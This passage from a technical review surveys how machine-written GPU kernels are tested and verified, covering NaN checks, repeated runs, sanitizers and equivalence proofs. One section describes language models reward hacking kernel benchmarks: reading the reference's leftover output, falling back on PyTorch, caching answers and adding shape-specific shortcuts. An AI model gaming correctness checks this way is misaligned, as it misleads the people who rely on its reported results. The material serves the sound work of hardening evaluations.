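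Shah and Shrestha were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model that multiplies an internal state by a decay factor at each of 1,000 positions. One parameter drifted until the factor exceeded 1. Over 1,000 positions, a factor of 1.1 grows to about 10⁴¹, which is beyond the range of fp32. The run produced a NaN near step 250, and they traced it to the formula for the decay. A kernel that replaced the NaN with 0 could have hidden the problem.

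To test for this, the tester puts NaNs and positive and negative infinities at known positions in the input and runs both programs. The two outputs must have NaNs at the same positions, and infinities at the same positions with the same signs. A rule that the output contain no NaNs would reject some correct programs. For example, if one element of an RMSNorm row is infinite, the root mean square is infinite too, so the finite elements become 0 and the infinite one becomes ∞/∞, which is NaN.

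The test program can also miss NaNs. If it rejects a kernel when `max_error > tolerance`, a kernel with a NaN error passes, because the comparison is false. Changing the condition to `not (max_error <= tolerance)` fixes this.

Testers can also use NaNs as markers. If the tester fills the output buffer with NaNs before the kernel runs, any NaN left where the reference has a number shows that the kernel didn't write there. This would expose the softmax kernel that skips half its outputs, unless the kernel clears the buffer first. NaNs placed in the unused memory between rows can reveal a kernel that reads this memory and multiplies it by zero, since 0 × NaN is NaN.

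### Running the same input again

A kernel with a missing barrier may return different results for the same input. To detect this, the tester runs the kernel several times on one input and compares the outputs byte for byte. Comparing values instead would treat identical NaNs as different, and 0 and −0 as equal.

Shah and Shrestha use five runs. If a race changes the output in one run out of a hundred, there is only about a 5 percent chance that it changes the output in any of the five.

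Running a kernel repeatedly and comparing the outputs can miss reads of uninitialised memory. PyTorch reuses the memory of deleted tensors, so the kernel may read the same leftover values every time. Filling a block of memory with new values and then releasing it between runs makes the outputs more likely to differ.

### Shared buffers and changed inputs

A kernel's wrapper code may avoid repeated memory allocation by returning the same output buffer on every call. The second call then overwrites the first result. If a program computes y₁ = f(x₁) and y₂ = f(x₂), both names refer to the same memory, so y₁ − y₂ is 0 whatever the inputs were. A test misses this bug if it compares each output with the reference before making the next call.

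The tester can expose a reused output buffer by calling the kernel twice on different inputs, keeping both outputs, and checking that they occupy separate memory and that the first hasn't changed. The tester has to keep both because PyTorch may legitimately reuse a deleted tensor's memory for the next one. The output also shouldn't share memory with an input unless the reference's output does too, as with a transpose in PyTorch. Shah and Shrestha describe a machine-written matrix multiplication whose recorded speedup of 4.04 came from reusing a buffer in this way.

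To check whether a kernel changes its inputs, the tester copies them before the run and compares the bytes afterwards. The reference needs its own copy of the inputs. If a ReLU kernel overwrites its input and the reference then uses the same tensor, the reference receives no negative values and returns the same output as the kernel. Running a kernel repeatedly on one tensor catches some of these faults. For example, a kernel that doubles its input in place returns 2x, then 4x. Repeated runs don't catch the ReLU kernel, because applying ReLU a second time changes nothing.

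### Other legal shapes

A tester who runs a kernel on a new input shape needs a tolerance to compare output values, but not to detect a crash, a rejected input, or an output of the wrong shape.

Whether that counts as a fault depends on which shapes the kernel is specified to support. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) gives the example of an attention kernel that supports vectors of length 64, 128 and 256 and must report an error for any other length. The test tries lengths such as 63, 65 and 129. A kernel satisfies this contract if it reports an error for length 96, but not if it returns wrong numbers without an error.

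### Writing down what a kernel promises

In a single-author preprint, Veit proposes a written contract for every kernel. A name such as "FP8 attention kernel" doesn't specify which FP8 format the inputs use, how precise the accumulator is, or whether the output is FP8 or bf16. Two kernels can fit the name and still disagree at a tolerance of 10⁻². A contract states which operations it covers, what inputs it allows, how the output must relate to a named reference, and how to test this.

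Contracts also matter when code moves between GPUs. Veit cites tests by Wen and colleagues, who ran 87,840 model variants on five platforms. Outputs disagreed with those from an NVIDIA H200 for 0.2 percent of the models on an AMD GPU and 14.1 percent on an Apple one. On AMD, a normalisation function replaced NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data, and on Apple, merely reshaping a tensor turned NaNs into 0. AMD also accepted about 1,700 out-of-range indices that caused errors on NVIDIA.

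Veit requires each contract's test to accept a known correct implementation and reject one that passes basic tests but breaks the contract. The numbers in the example contracts need more work, though. The attention contract allows a relative error of 10⁻³ in bf16, but if the kernel stores its output in bf16, correct rounding alone can cause an error of almost 4 × 10⁻³.

Veit sorts the contracts into twelve classes. Shah and Shrestha turned the idea into a program with twelve checks, which they call gates. They reuse many of Veit's labels, but only ORD-01, ORD-02, CMP-03 and EXC-01 mean roughly the same thing in both works. The last column gives their audit results as a share of the kernels to which each gate applied.

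| Label | Veit's contract | Shah and Shrestha's gate | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-01 | Keeps the declared accumulator format | Correct in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 (11.3%) |
| PRC-02 | As stable as a standard stable algorithm | Keeps an fp32 total for fp16 inputs | 352 (13.8%) |
| PRC-03 | Follows a declared rule for subnormals | None | – |
| PRC-04 | Scale factors don't affect training | None | – |
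| ORD-01 | Any order of addition stays within a bound | Reordered sums stay within a bound | 351 (13.7%) |
| ORD-02 | Repeats as exactly as declared | Five runs agree byte for byte | 126 (4.9%) |
| ORD-03 | Same result on any number of GPUs | Correct on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 (5.3%) |
| CMP-01 | Fused kernel matches the separate steps | Correct on random and extreme inputs | 608 (23.6%) |
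| CMP-02 | All autotuner settings agree | Correct gradients | Not run |
| CMP-03 | Works at every shape it claims | Correct at other shapes | 420 (18.1%) |
| EXC-01 | Follows a declared rule for NaN and infinity | NaNs and infinities match the reference | 868 (34.2%) |
| EXC-02 | Follows a declared rule for bad indices | Treats subnormals like the reference | 238 (9.3%) |
| RES-01 | None | Output is on the same device as the input | 45 (1.8%) |
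| RES-02 | None | Compiled kernel fits the hardware | Not run |

The ORD-02 gate also looks for reused output buffers, but none of the twelve gates checks for changed inputs.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha ran ten of the gates on Triton kernels from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of 8,920 records of a language model replacing a PyTorch module. They selected 3,134 kernels by type of operation and kept those that the Dr. Kernel system appeared to have accepted.

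| | Failed a tolerance-free check | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 1,043 (39.5%) | 1,639 (62.1%) |
| Without the NaN and infinity check | 229 (8.7%) | 1,132 (42.9%) |

The first column counts mismatched NaNs or infinities (868 kernels), outputs that changed between runs (126), shared output buffers (25), GPU errors during testing (16) and kernels that failed to run at all (62). Some kernels failed more than one check. Shah and Shrestha left subnormals out of this column because many production kernels replace them with 0 on purpose. The column also excludes kernels that rejected a new shape; including them would add 40 kernels.

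The collection doesn't record whether each kernel was correct. Shah and Shrestha inferred that the system had accepted a kernel if its record showed a speedup above zero, because the system seemed to time only kernels that had passed. This inference isn't fully reliable, since one record showed a speedup of 36 for a kernel whose output the auditors' program couldn't read.

The result doesn't depend much on this inference. Shah and Shrestha also ran their own copy of KernelBench's check on all 2,638 kernels, with a tolerance of 10⁻². Of the 2,472 kernels that passed, 958 (39 percent) failed a tolerance-free check. With the tighter fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴, KernelBench's check still accepted 1,263 kernels that their verifier rejected.

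To show that their copy was faithful, they ran KernelBench's original code on 1,030 of the kernels, and the two gave the same verdict for 98.5 percent. This supports the claim that KernelBench accepts these kernels, but it doesn't show that the gates' rejections are correct.

Shah and Shrestha tested the gates on 19 deliberately broken kernels, all of which the verifier rejected, and on seven of their own kernels that they had verified separately, all of which passed. The second result is weak evidence that the verifier accepts correct kernels, because they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances and the shape gate applied to only one. Another kernel had originally failed that gate because it lacked an input check. They added the check to both the kernel and its reference, and the gate no longer applied. The sample is also small. A verifier that wrongly rejected one correct kernel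 in four would still pass all seven 13 percent of the time.

They also manually examined 31 kernels that KernelBench had accepted and their verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the check. They had picked cases from every type of failure, so these proportions don't represent the whole collection.

A second audit covered 213 CUDA C++ kernels from Sakana AI. Excluding precision failures, 20.2 percent of the kernels had a violation, mostly because they worked at only one shape. The published breakdown lists no mismatched NaNs, so this fault may be less common outside the Triton collection.

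### Must a kernel copy the reference on NaN inputs?

Most of the 39.5 percent comes from inputs the kernels may never have been meant to support. KernelBench-style tasks supply ordinary random numbers and don't mention NaNs. A model that writes `tl.maximum(x, 0)` gets Triton's documented behaviour, and a user whose data contain no NaNs will never see a difference.

Shah and Shrestha reply that, under their rule for drop-in replacements described earlier, a kernel presented as a replacement for a particular PyTorch module must match that module's NaNs too. This is convincing for anyone who uses the kernel in a training program, because an overflow in the previous layer can also produce a NaN. The rule is a less convincing basis for judging the model that wrote the kernel, since nobody had told the model about the requirement.

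Veit's contracts let a kernel declare that it passes NaNs on, masks them, or raises an error. A ReLU kernel that declares that it replaces NaN with 0 could satisfy such a contract and still fail Shah and Shrestha's gate. For generated kernels, it seems simplest to state the NaN rule in the task and then test it.

That defence does not apply to a kernel that creates NaNs itself. One RMSNorm kernel in the audit returned a NaN for an input of 10⁶, although KernelBench's check had accepted the kernel at both tolerances.

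### Is byte-identical repetition a fair demand?

Atomic additions are a legitimate way to compute a sum, even though the result can vary from run to run. Veit cites measurements showing that PyTorch's own `scatter_reduce` and `index_add` functions vary by a few parts in a million on an H100, so they would fail the byte comparison under their default settings. Forcing the same order every time can also reduce throughput. Veit cites a loss of up to 37.9 percent for the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel.

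But a developer who can repeat a run exactly can find the cause of a failure much more easily. Small variations also add up during training. In another experiment that Veit cites, researchers trained 1,000 pairs of models with non-deterministic additions, and every model ended with different weights, although the loss curves looked the same.

It seems fair to demand identical bytes from a kernel only if the reference repeats exactly or the user needs exact repetition. Veit lets a kernel declare one of three levels: identical bytes, agreement within a relative 10⁻⁷, or no guarantee. The middle level is hardly usable, because neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 1 differ by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

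For sums and matrix products, a tester can tell harmless reordering from a race by using small whole numbers as inputs. If the entries of two matrices lie between −3 and 3, no product exceeds 9 in size, and a sum of 4,096 products stays below 37,000. An fp32 accumulator holds every partial sum exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference. If an fp32 output changes between runs, the kernel has a fault. With these inputs, the tester can also compare the output exactly with the reference.

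Requiring identical bytes has little effect on the audit's main figure. With both disputed checks removed, 103 kernels (3.9 percent) still fail because they share a buffer, cause a GPU error or don't run. Shah and Shrestha suspect that some of the 62 that don't run fail because of a software installation problem rather than a fault in the kernel.

### Watching memory and threads during a run

A kernel can also do something illegal without affecting the output. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* manual describes four tools that watch a program while it runs:

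- memcheck reports reads and writes outside allocated memory, and misaligned ones.
- racecheck reports threads that access the same place in shared memory without a guaranteed order, if at least one of them writes.
- initcheck reports reads of memory that nothing has written to.
- synccheck reports misused barriers, such as a barrier inside a condition that only some threads of a block satisfy.

Each tool needs its own run. By default the program returns exit code 0 even if it finds errors, so an automated system that reads only the exit code will record a pass unless the `--error-exitcode` option is set to a nonzero value.

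memcheck can miss a kernel that writes past the end of a tensor in PyTorch. PyTorch requests large blocks of memory from the GPU and divides them among its tensors, so the write may land in a neighbouring tensor, which is still allocated memory. Turning off this caching during the test gives each tensor its own allocation.

racecheck can detect a race even on a run where the threads happen to finish in a harmless order. That is how it flagged the softmax kernel without a barrier that KernelBench had accepted. The warnings that Martínez and Sorensen saw for NVIDIA's own matrix multiplications may have a similar origin to a case in the manual, which says that racecheck's "warning" level includes hazards that experienced programmers create on purpose. A system that rejects every kernel with a warning could therefore reject good ones.

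According to NVIDIA, racecheck covers only shared memory. In GEAK's kernel for the mean of exp(x), one block sets the output to zero while others may already be adding to it. The output is in global memory, so racecheck wouldn't report this race. Ruling out races on every input requires a proof.

These tools see only the inputs that the tester runs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, combine memcheck-style monitoring with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. For a convolution with input size H, padding P, dilation D, filter size K and stride S, the output size is

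(H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1)/S + 1

The solver might return H = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, which gives an output of 126. GPU-Fuzz then excludes one of these values and runs the solver again to get a new combination. It runs each case under Compute Sanitizer.

The tool found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were illegal memory accesses, and five of those corrupted memory without any error message. One example is a PyTorch call that pools a small tensor into an output 67,108,607 columns wide. With 40 channels, the output has 2.7 billion elements, more than a signed 32-bit integer can index. Deriving the constraints for 13 families of operators took two people about a month, so the method suits a library better than a single generated kernel.

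### Finding NaNs inside a kernel

A NaN can also appear and vanish within one kernel. *FlowFPX* (2024) calls this a "NaN kill" and warns that it can invalidate a result without the user noticing. CPUs set a flag when an operation overflows or produces a NaN, but Rathnasuriya and colleagues note that GPUs lack such flags. Software therefore has to check the values.

*FPChecker* (2019) adds these checks at compile time and reports the line of code where an exception occurred. It needs the source code, so it can't check closed libraries such as cuBLAS. GPU-FPX, by Li, Laguna and colleagues, instead modifies the compiled program as it loads. After each floating-point instruction it supports, it checks whether the result is NaN, infinite or subnormal. It also tracks NaNs into comparisons, where `if a < b` takes the "else" branch whenever a or b is NaN.

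Li, Laguna and colleagues ran GPU-FPX on 151 scientific and machine-learning programs and found 26 serious, previously unreported exceptions, all on the programs' own test inputs. On average, GPU-FPX ran 16 times as fast as BinFPE, an earlier exception detector. Its list of supported instructions covers fp32 and fp64 arithmetic but not tensor cores, so in a bf16 matrix multiplication it would probably detect a NaN only after the tensor core had returned it.

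Testers can search automatically for inputs that cause exceptions. *Finding Inputs that Trigger Floating-Point Exceptions in GPUs via Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes a search method that needs no source code and found such inputs for about 72 percent of the functions tested.

Some floating-point exceptions are harmless. For example, when the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is computed in fp32 at x = −100, exp(100) overflows to infinity and the result is 0. The exact answer is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so 0 is accurate enough for most users. A detector would still report the overflow, and someone would have to decide that it is harmless.

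## Kernels that pass the test without doing the computation

A system that keeps the fastest kernels that pass a test will favour kernels that exploit any weakness in it, whereas a programmer's accidental mistakes don't depend on the test. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines as improving an easily computed measure of success without improving the real objective.

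Training can reinforce such kernels. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write CUDA kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks. A kernel that failed the correctness check scored 0, and one that passed scored

S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's time) / (kernel's time)

A correct kernel that runs 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch scores 1.5. A kernel that returns its input unchanged and runs 374 times as fast as PyTorch, like the ReLU kernel described below, would score 374.3.

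A kernel that passes by cheating can have a large effect on training even if it is slow. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 kernels per task, and the update used each kernel's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 15 kernels fail and one passes by cheating, that one gets a normalised score of nearly 4, whatever its speed. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent cheating with a 7-billion-parameter model that could rarely solve the tasks. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which still cheated sometimes.

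### Four ways past a correctness check

A kernel can return an answer that the reference implementation left in memory. KernelBench's evaluation program used to run the reference just before the candidate. PyTorch reuses released memory, so the candidate's new output tensor could occupy memory that still held the reference's answer. Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists kernels that passed without computing anything.

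A candidate can also call the operation it was supposed to replace. Some of the kernels in *Kevin* called PyTorch's ReLU. Others inherited the reference's `forward` function, or wrapped a broken CUDA kernel in a `try` statement that fell back on PyTorch. The Stanford lab also saw candidates that contained a real CUDA kernel but never called it.

Another method is to store an output and return it on later calls. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on neural processing units, lists candidates that reuse old outputs, memorise published test cases or recognise an input by its identity. A stored answer can pass if the tester checks only the first call.

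Finally, a candidate can rely on predictable inputs. The inputs in KernelBench's ReLU task are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input as is when its shape matches the task's 4,096 × 393,216, and runs a real ReLU kernel otherwise. The benchmark recorded a 374× speedup. Tests on other shapes would not expose the shortcut, because the candidate computes ReLU correctly for them.

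### What developers changed

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025 with claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm these speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and avoided the correctness check in some cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to a system marking its own homework. The company said it had strengthened its evaluation, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*.

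Sakana's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several initial states and input configurations (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). They also ran their system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13x. It fell to 1.49x when they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered compromised. They excluded most of these only because the PyTorch reference was inefficient, and a correct kernel can legitimately beat an inefficient reference, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone.

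One example comes from a flawed task that applies softmax to a single number. The result is always 1, so a kernel that ignores its input and hard-codes that constant into the formula is correct. One such kernel ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

KernelBench v0.1 repaired several such tasks. It also made the hidden state of recurrent networks an explicit input, so no state carries over between calls. A new function, `rand_mix`, draws inputs from normal, uniform, Laplace, exponential or lognormal distributions, but the tester has to switch it on. Exponential and lognormal inputs are always positive, so they would not expose the ReLU shortcut. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab still recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits appear after each repair.

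The repairs did not remove every constant task. *KernelBench-Verified* excludes three whose correct output is always zero. One takes the maximum of each row and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly on all three, with recorded speedups of 34x to 235x.

*CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes another model trained to write kernels, found that five random inputs were too few for reliable validation. But the ReLU shortcut would pass no matter how many inputs the tester drew from the task's own generator.

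### A procedure for testing untrusted code

Combining these repairs gives the following procedure:

1. **Save the candidate's code, then draw the inputs.** The model can't write down answers to inputs that don't exist yet.
2. **Run the candidate in its own process.** Keep the reference and the comparison code in another, so that the candidate can't read the expected answer or replace the function that checks it. Baronio and colleagues isolated the candidate for a different reason, to stop an illegal memory access from crashing the training run.
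3. **Fill free GPU memory with NaNs and release it.** The candidate's output may land there, and the NaNs then act as the markers described earlier.
4. **Run the candidate before the reference.** There is then no correct answer in memory for it to pick up. Baronio and colleagues made this change.
5. **Give the reference untouched copies of the inputs.** Otherwise step 4 lets a candidate set the shared inputs to zero so that the two outputs agree, an exploit that *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists.
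6. **Put new values into the same input tensors and run the candidate again.** A candidate that recognises a tensor by its memory address will return its old answer, which no longer matches.
7. **Test hidden input distributions at the task's own shape.** This exposes the ReLU shortcut. The tester should report only whether the candidate passed, because a model that learns which distribution it failed can adjust to that one without fixing the fault.

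Marker values and repeated runs also help catch less deliberate faults. The softmax kernel described earlier, which read uninitialised memory, had a claimed speedup of 104.89×. Wafer's *Reward hacking in LLM-generated kernels* (2026) reports that it passed until the company added a check that repeated runs give the same output.

None of the seven steps detects a library call, because its output is correct. To detect one, the tester has to inspect the source code or record which kernels the GPU runs.

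### How many kernels failed on hidden inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* tests every candidate on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Seven models each made five attempts at every task. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model produced a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on a hidden distribution. Of these, 26 were single operations, 7 were fused sequences and 2 were whole networks.

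This is a count of tasks, not kernels. Seven models and 250 tasks give 1,750 combinations of model and task, so between 35 and 245 of them (2 to 14 percent) had such a failure. The negated inputs caused the most failures.

Some of these kernels contain ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalisation uses the inaccurate variance formula described earlier. Its error was below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and 0.089 when multiplied by 0.01. Failure on the hidden inputs doesn't reveal whether the cause is a numerical mistake or an exploit, but the tester should reject the kernel in either case.

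### Source-code rules and language-model reviewers

Baronio and colleagues gave a score of 0 to any kernel that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, `try`, `except` or `pass`. Such rules are fast and deterministic, but they only check which words appear in the code, not what the code does. For example, `x.clamp(min=0)` computes ReLU in PyTorch without using any of the forbidden words. A plain text search for `pass` would also reject a correct kernel with the comment "first pass".

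A language model can instead read the whole program and judge whether it computes the right function. Lange and colleagues built three reviewers, each tuned on 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The reviewer for compilation errors was right 82 percent of the time, the one for memory errors 80 percent, and the one for numerical errors 73 percent. With only 30 kernels, the 73 percent figure is compatible with a true accuracy of about 56 to 86 percent. Lange and colleagues report similar performance on about 20 new kernels.

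The reviewer's 73 percent accuracy is too low for it to give the final verdict. Suppose 80 of 1,000 accepted kernels are wrong, based on the earlier rough estimate of 8 percent, and the reviewer is equally accurate on correct and wrong kernels. It would flag 58 of the wrong kernels and miss 22. It would also flag 248 correct ones, so about four out of five flagged kernels would be false alarms.

Lange and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the reviewers before the hardware test. Their system generates eight kernels at a time and tests the four with the most votes on the GPU. A reviewer's mistake can discard a good kernel or waste GPU time, but it can't by itself get a wrong kernel accepted. With the reviewers, the share of tested kernels that were valid rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent for forward passes.

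*KernelBench-Verified* used reviewers after the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read 453 kernels that had passed all four distributions and were faster than PyTorch:

| Flagged by | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 |
| Neither | 405 |

Of the six kernels that both Claude and GPT-5.5 flagged, manual review classified four as exploits and two as legitimate specialisations for the task's dimensions. Those four are 0.9 percent of the 453 kernels, but the share of wrong kernels is probably higher. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged are incorrect simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly differ from PyTorch on NaNs and other edge cases.

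The four "genuine exploits" also vary. One, by Kimi K2.6, is clearly wrong. The task multiplies each column of a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix by its own target of 1 or −1, then averages a loss over the whole matrix. The kernel applies the targets to the rows instead. For random inputs, its average typically differs from the correct one by only about 0.00001, well within the tolerance of about 0.002. This looks like an ordinary indexing mistake that the averaging hides. A matrix with larger numbers in one column than in the others could expose it.

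Another of the four computes a cumulative product, where each output is the product of all the inputs up to that point. The kernel fills the output with zeros and stops multiplying once the running product reaches exactly 0. Multiplying 0 by any finite number gives 0, so the output is wrong only if an infinity or a NaN appears later in the row, as GPT-5.5 pointed out. Another reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, objected incorrectly that the kernel would give wrong results for inputs of 1 or more. The kernel never stops early on such inputs, because their product never reaches 0. The manual review still counted the kernel as an exploit.

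The other two are borderline as well. One replaces the length of a vector made up of 32 normalized vectors with √32, which is correct unless one of them is zero. The other starts a recurrent network from zeros instead of the random numbers the reference uses, but the difference nearly vanishes after 512 steps.

For these four tasks, the researchers removed the input generator and the exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the four exploits reappeared, which is encouraging, but four tasks are too few to show how well the method works in general.

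Testers have to measure a reviewer's error rate on kernels they have independently confirmed to be correct or incorrect, including known exploits. They should measure it again after training a model against that reviewer, because the model may have learned to write code that the reviewer misjudges.

### A fault on one particular input

Suppose a kernel returns zeros if the first two fp32 numbers in its input have two particular bit patterns, and is correct otherwise. Trying all 2⁶⁴ combinations of the two numbers would take about 12 billion years at 21 milliseconds each, the median checking time that Shi measured for Liger kernels. Keeping the test inputs secret doesn't help either, because the kernel is correct on any input without those two patterns.

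The same is true of any finite set of tests. As long as one input remains untested, there is a program that gives the right answer on every test and a wrong answer on that input.

None of the cases above contains a trigger this narrow. Rewarding a model only for speed doesn't encourage one, since the extra comparison saves no time, but someone who wants to sabotage a kernel would have a reason to add it. To rule out such a trigger, the tester has to examine the code as well as its outputs.

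## Proving that a kernel matches its specification

A proof is based on the code and covers every input of a stated kind, so it can also rule out rare triggers such as the two bit patterns above. It needs a specification, which states exactly what the kernel should return and can be a formula or a second program. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so each practical method either restricts the kernels it accepts or needs someone to supply parts of the proof.

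A tester can prove that a finished kernel always gives the same result as another program, a task called equivalence checking. Alternatively, a language model can write the kernel and its proof together, in a programming language whose verifier rejects code without a valid proof.

### A tiled and an untiled dot product

Suppose two kernels compute the dot product of (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃) and (b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃). The untiled kernel uses one thread and adds from left to right:

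((a₀b₀ + a₁b₁) + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃

The tiled kernel uses two threads. Thread 0 stores a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ in shared memory and thread 1 stores a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. Both wait at a barrier, and then thread 0 adds the two partial sums.

An equivalence checker treats the eight inputs as symbols and expands both kernels' results. Each result is the sum of the same four products, so their difference is zero and the kernels agree on all real numbers.

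If the second tile starts at index 1 instead of 2, the tiled kernel returns a₀b₀ + 2a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which differs from the correct result by a₁b₁ − a₃b₃. When a₁ and b₁ are 1 and the other inputs are 0, the kernel returns 2 instead of 1.

### How Volta compares compiled kernels

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe Volta, a tool that automates this comparison. It works in four steps:

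1. **Read the compiled code.** Volta takes both kernels as PTX, the lowest-level GPU code that NVIDIA documents. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the source.
2. **Run the threads on symbols.** Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next. Memory cells hold expressions such as a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ instead of numbers.
3. **Look for races and deadlocks.** For each cell, Volta records which threads have read or written it and which threads have synchronised with them since. If the tiled dot product lacks its barrier, thread 0 reads the second partial sum too early, and Volta reports a race when thread 1 writes to that cell. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock.
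4. **Compare the expressions.** Volta brings the two expressions for each output into a standard form and checks whether their difference is zero.

A GPU can interleave its threads in an enormous number of ways, but Volta tries only one. Driscoll and colleagues proved that one is enough for the kernels Volta accepts, because every order leads to the same expressions or to an error. They checked the central lemma with the proof assistant Agda, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

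Attention kernels also need exponentials. For two inputs, an ordinary softmax and one that subtracts M first return

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁) and e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M))

Cross-multiplying gives e^(2x₀−M) + e^(x₀+x₁−M) on both sides, so the two fractions are equal. Volta reduces such questions to whether a sum of terms p·e^h is zero, where p and h are polynomials in the inputs. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if no two exponents are equal or differ only by a constant, the sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero, so Volta only has to compare coefficients. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not decide the same comparison for three FlashAttention kernels, even with the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) and five minutes to run.

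### What Volta can and cannot prove

Volta accepts a kernel only if its number of threads, tensor sizes, branches and memory addresses don't depend on the values in the tensors. Driscoll and colleagues call such kernels structured CTAs (CTA is NVIDIA's term for a block). They include most matrix products, convolutions and attention kernels, but not sorting or selecting the largest k values, because the next step in those depends on comparisons between data. The kernel with the hidden trigger in the previous section also branches on the data, so Volta would reject it.

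Within this class, Volta is sound, which means that if it accepts a pair of kernels, the blocks it compared return the same result for all real-valued inputs. It is also complete, so if it finds two results unequal, some real-valued input gives different outputs. The completeness proof covers addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials. Volta also handles maximum and minimum in the patterns that softmax kernels use, but the proof doesn't cover them. Volta doesn't support square roots, so it can't verify RMSNorm.

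| Kernels | Result | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 sums from an NVIDIA tutorial | 4 equivalent, 3 with races | under 0.01 s |
| 7 matrix products from another tutorial | All equivalent | 2.0 to 2.2 min |
| 3 FlashAttention kernels | All equivalent to plain attention | 2.6 to 2.7 min |
| 3 matrix products by Claude Code | All equivalent | 42 to 53 s |
| 1 convolution by a language model | Equivalent | 46 s |

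The three racy kernels in the table rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Volta also reported an error in a kernel pattern where 64 threads read from a 48-element array and the 16 that read past the end ignored the value. The code ran without errors on three generations of GPU, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can also miss this out-of-bounds read.

These proofs don't cover the whole kernel. Volta compares only the first blocks of the two kernels and assumes that the remaining blocks behave alike. A kernel that mishandles only a partly filled last block would pass. So would the textbook multiplication that launches too few blocks, because the launch code isn't part of the PTX. The seven matrix multiplication kernels from the tutorial each multiply 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 64 × 64 tiles, which requires 4,096 blocks. Checking every block of one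 kernel at two minutes each would take nearly six days on one processor core, but the work is easy to divide among many cores.

Volta also can't compare two kernels that divide the output among blocks differently, or compare a kernel with a PyTorch function. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that even if Volta supported individual PyTorch operations, it could check only about 242 of the 6,988 machine-written programs in their collection.

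### Random tests without rounding

Mirage, a program that searches for faster versions of tensor computations, tests equivalence with random inputs. It avoids rounding by calculating in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and results wrap around at p.

With p = 7, let a = (3, 5, 2, 6) and b = (4, 1, 6, 3). The untiled dot product is 47, which has remainder 5 when divided by 7. The two tiles give 17 and 30, whose remainders, 3 and 2, add up to 5. The order of addition makes no difference, so the tester needs no tolerance. The faulty version whose second tile starts at index 1 returns 34, whose remainder is 6 instead of 5.

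A wrong program can still pass by chance. If two results differ by a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero in the field, they agree on a random input with probability at most d/p. For the faulty dot product, d is 2, so with p = 101 one test would miss the fault at most 2 percent of the time, and three independent tests would all miss it less than once in 100,000 attempts. But a kernel that adds 101·a₀ to the right answer would pass every test, because 101 equals 0 modulo 101.

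Division works too, because every number except 0 has an inverse. For example, when p is 7, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, since 3 · 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. For exponentials, the method needs a base whose powers repeat. With p = 7, it can replace e^x with 2^x, whose values repeat every three steps because 2³ = 8 also leaves a remainder of 1. The rule 2^x · 2^y = 2^(x+y) still holds. However, exponents now wrap around at 3 while all other numbers wrap around at 7, so the result of one exponential can't be used as the exponent of another.

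Mirage applies these tests to a description of the computation in terms of tensor operations, whereas Volta reads the compiled code. Mirage would therefore not detect a barrier omitted at a lower level. Driscoll and colleagues also object that Mirage's identity test isn't provably sound.

### Checking one output for every input

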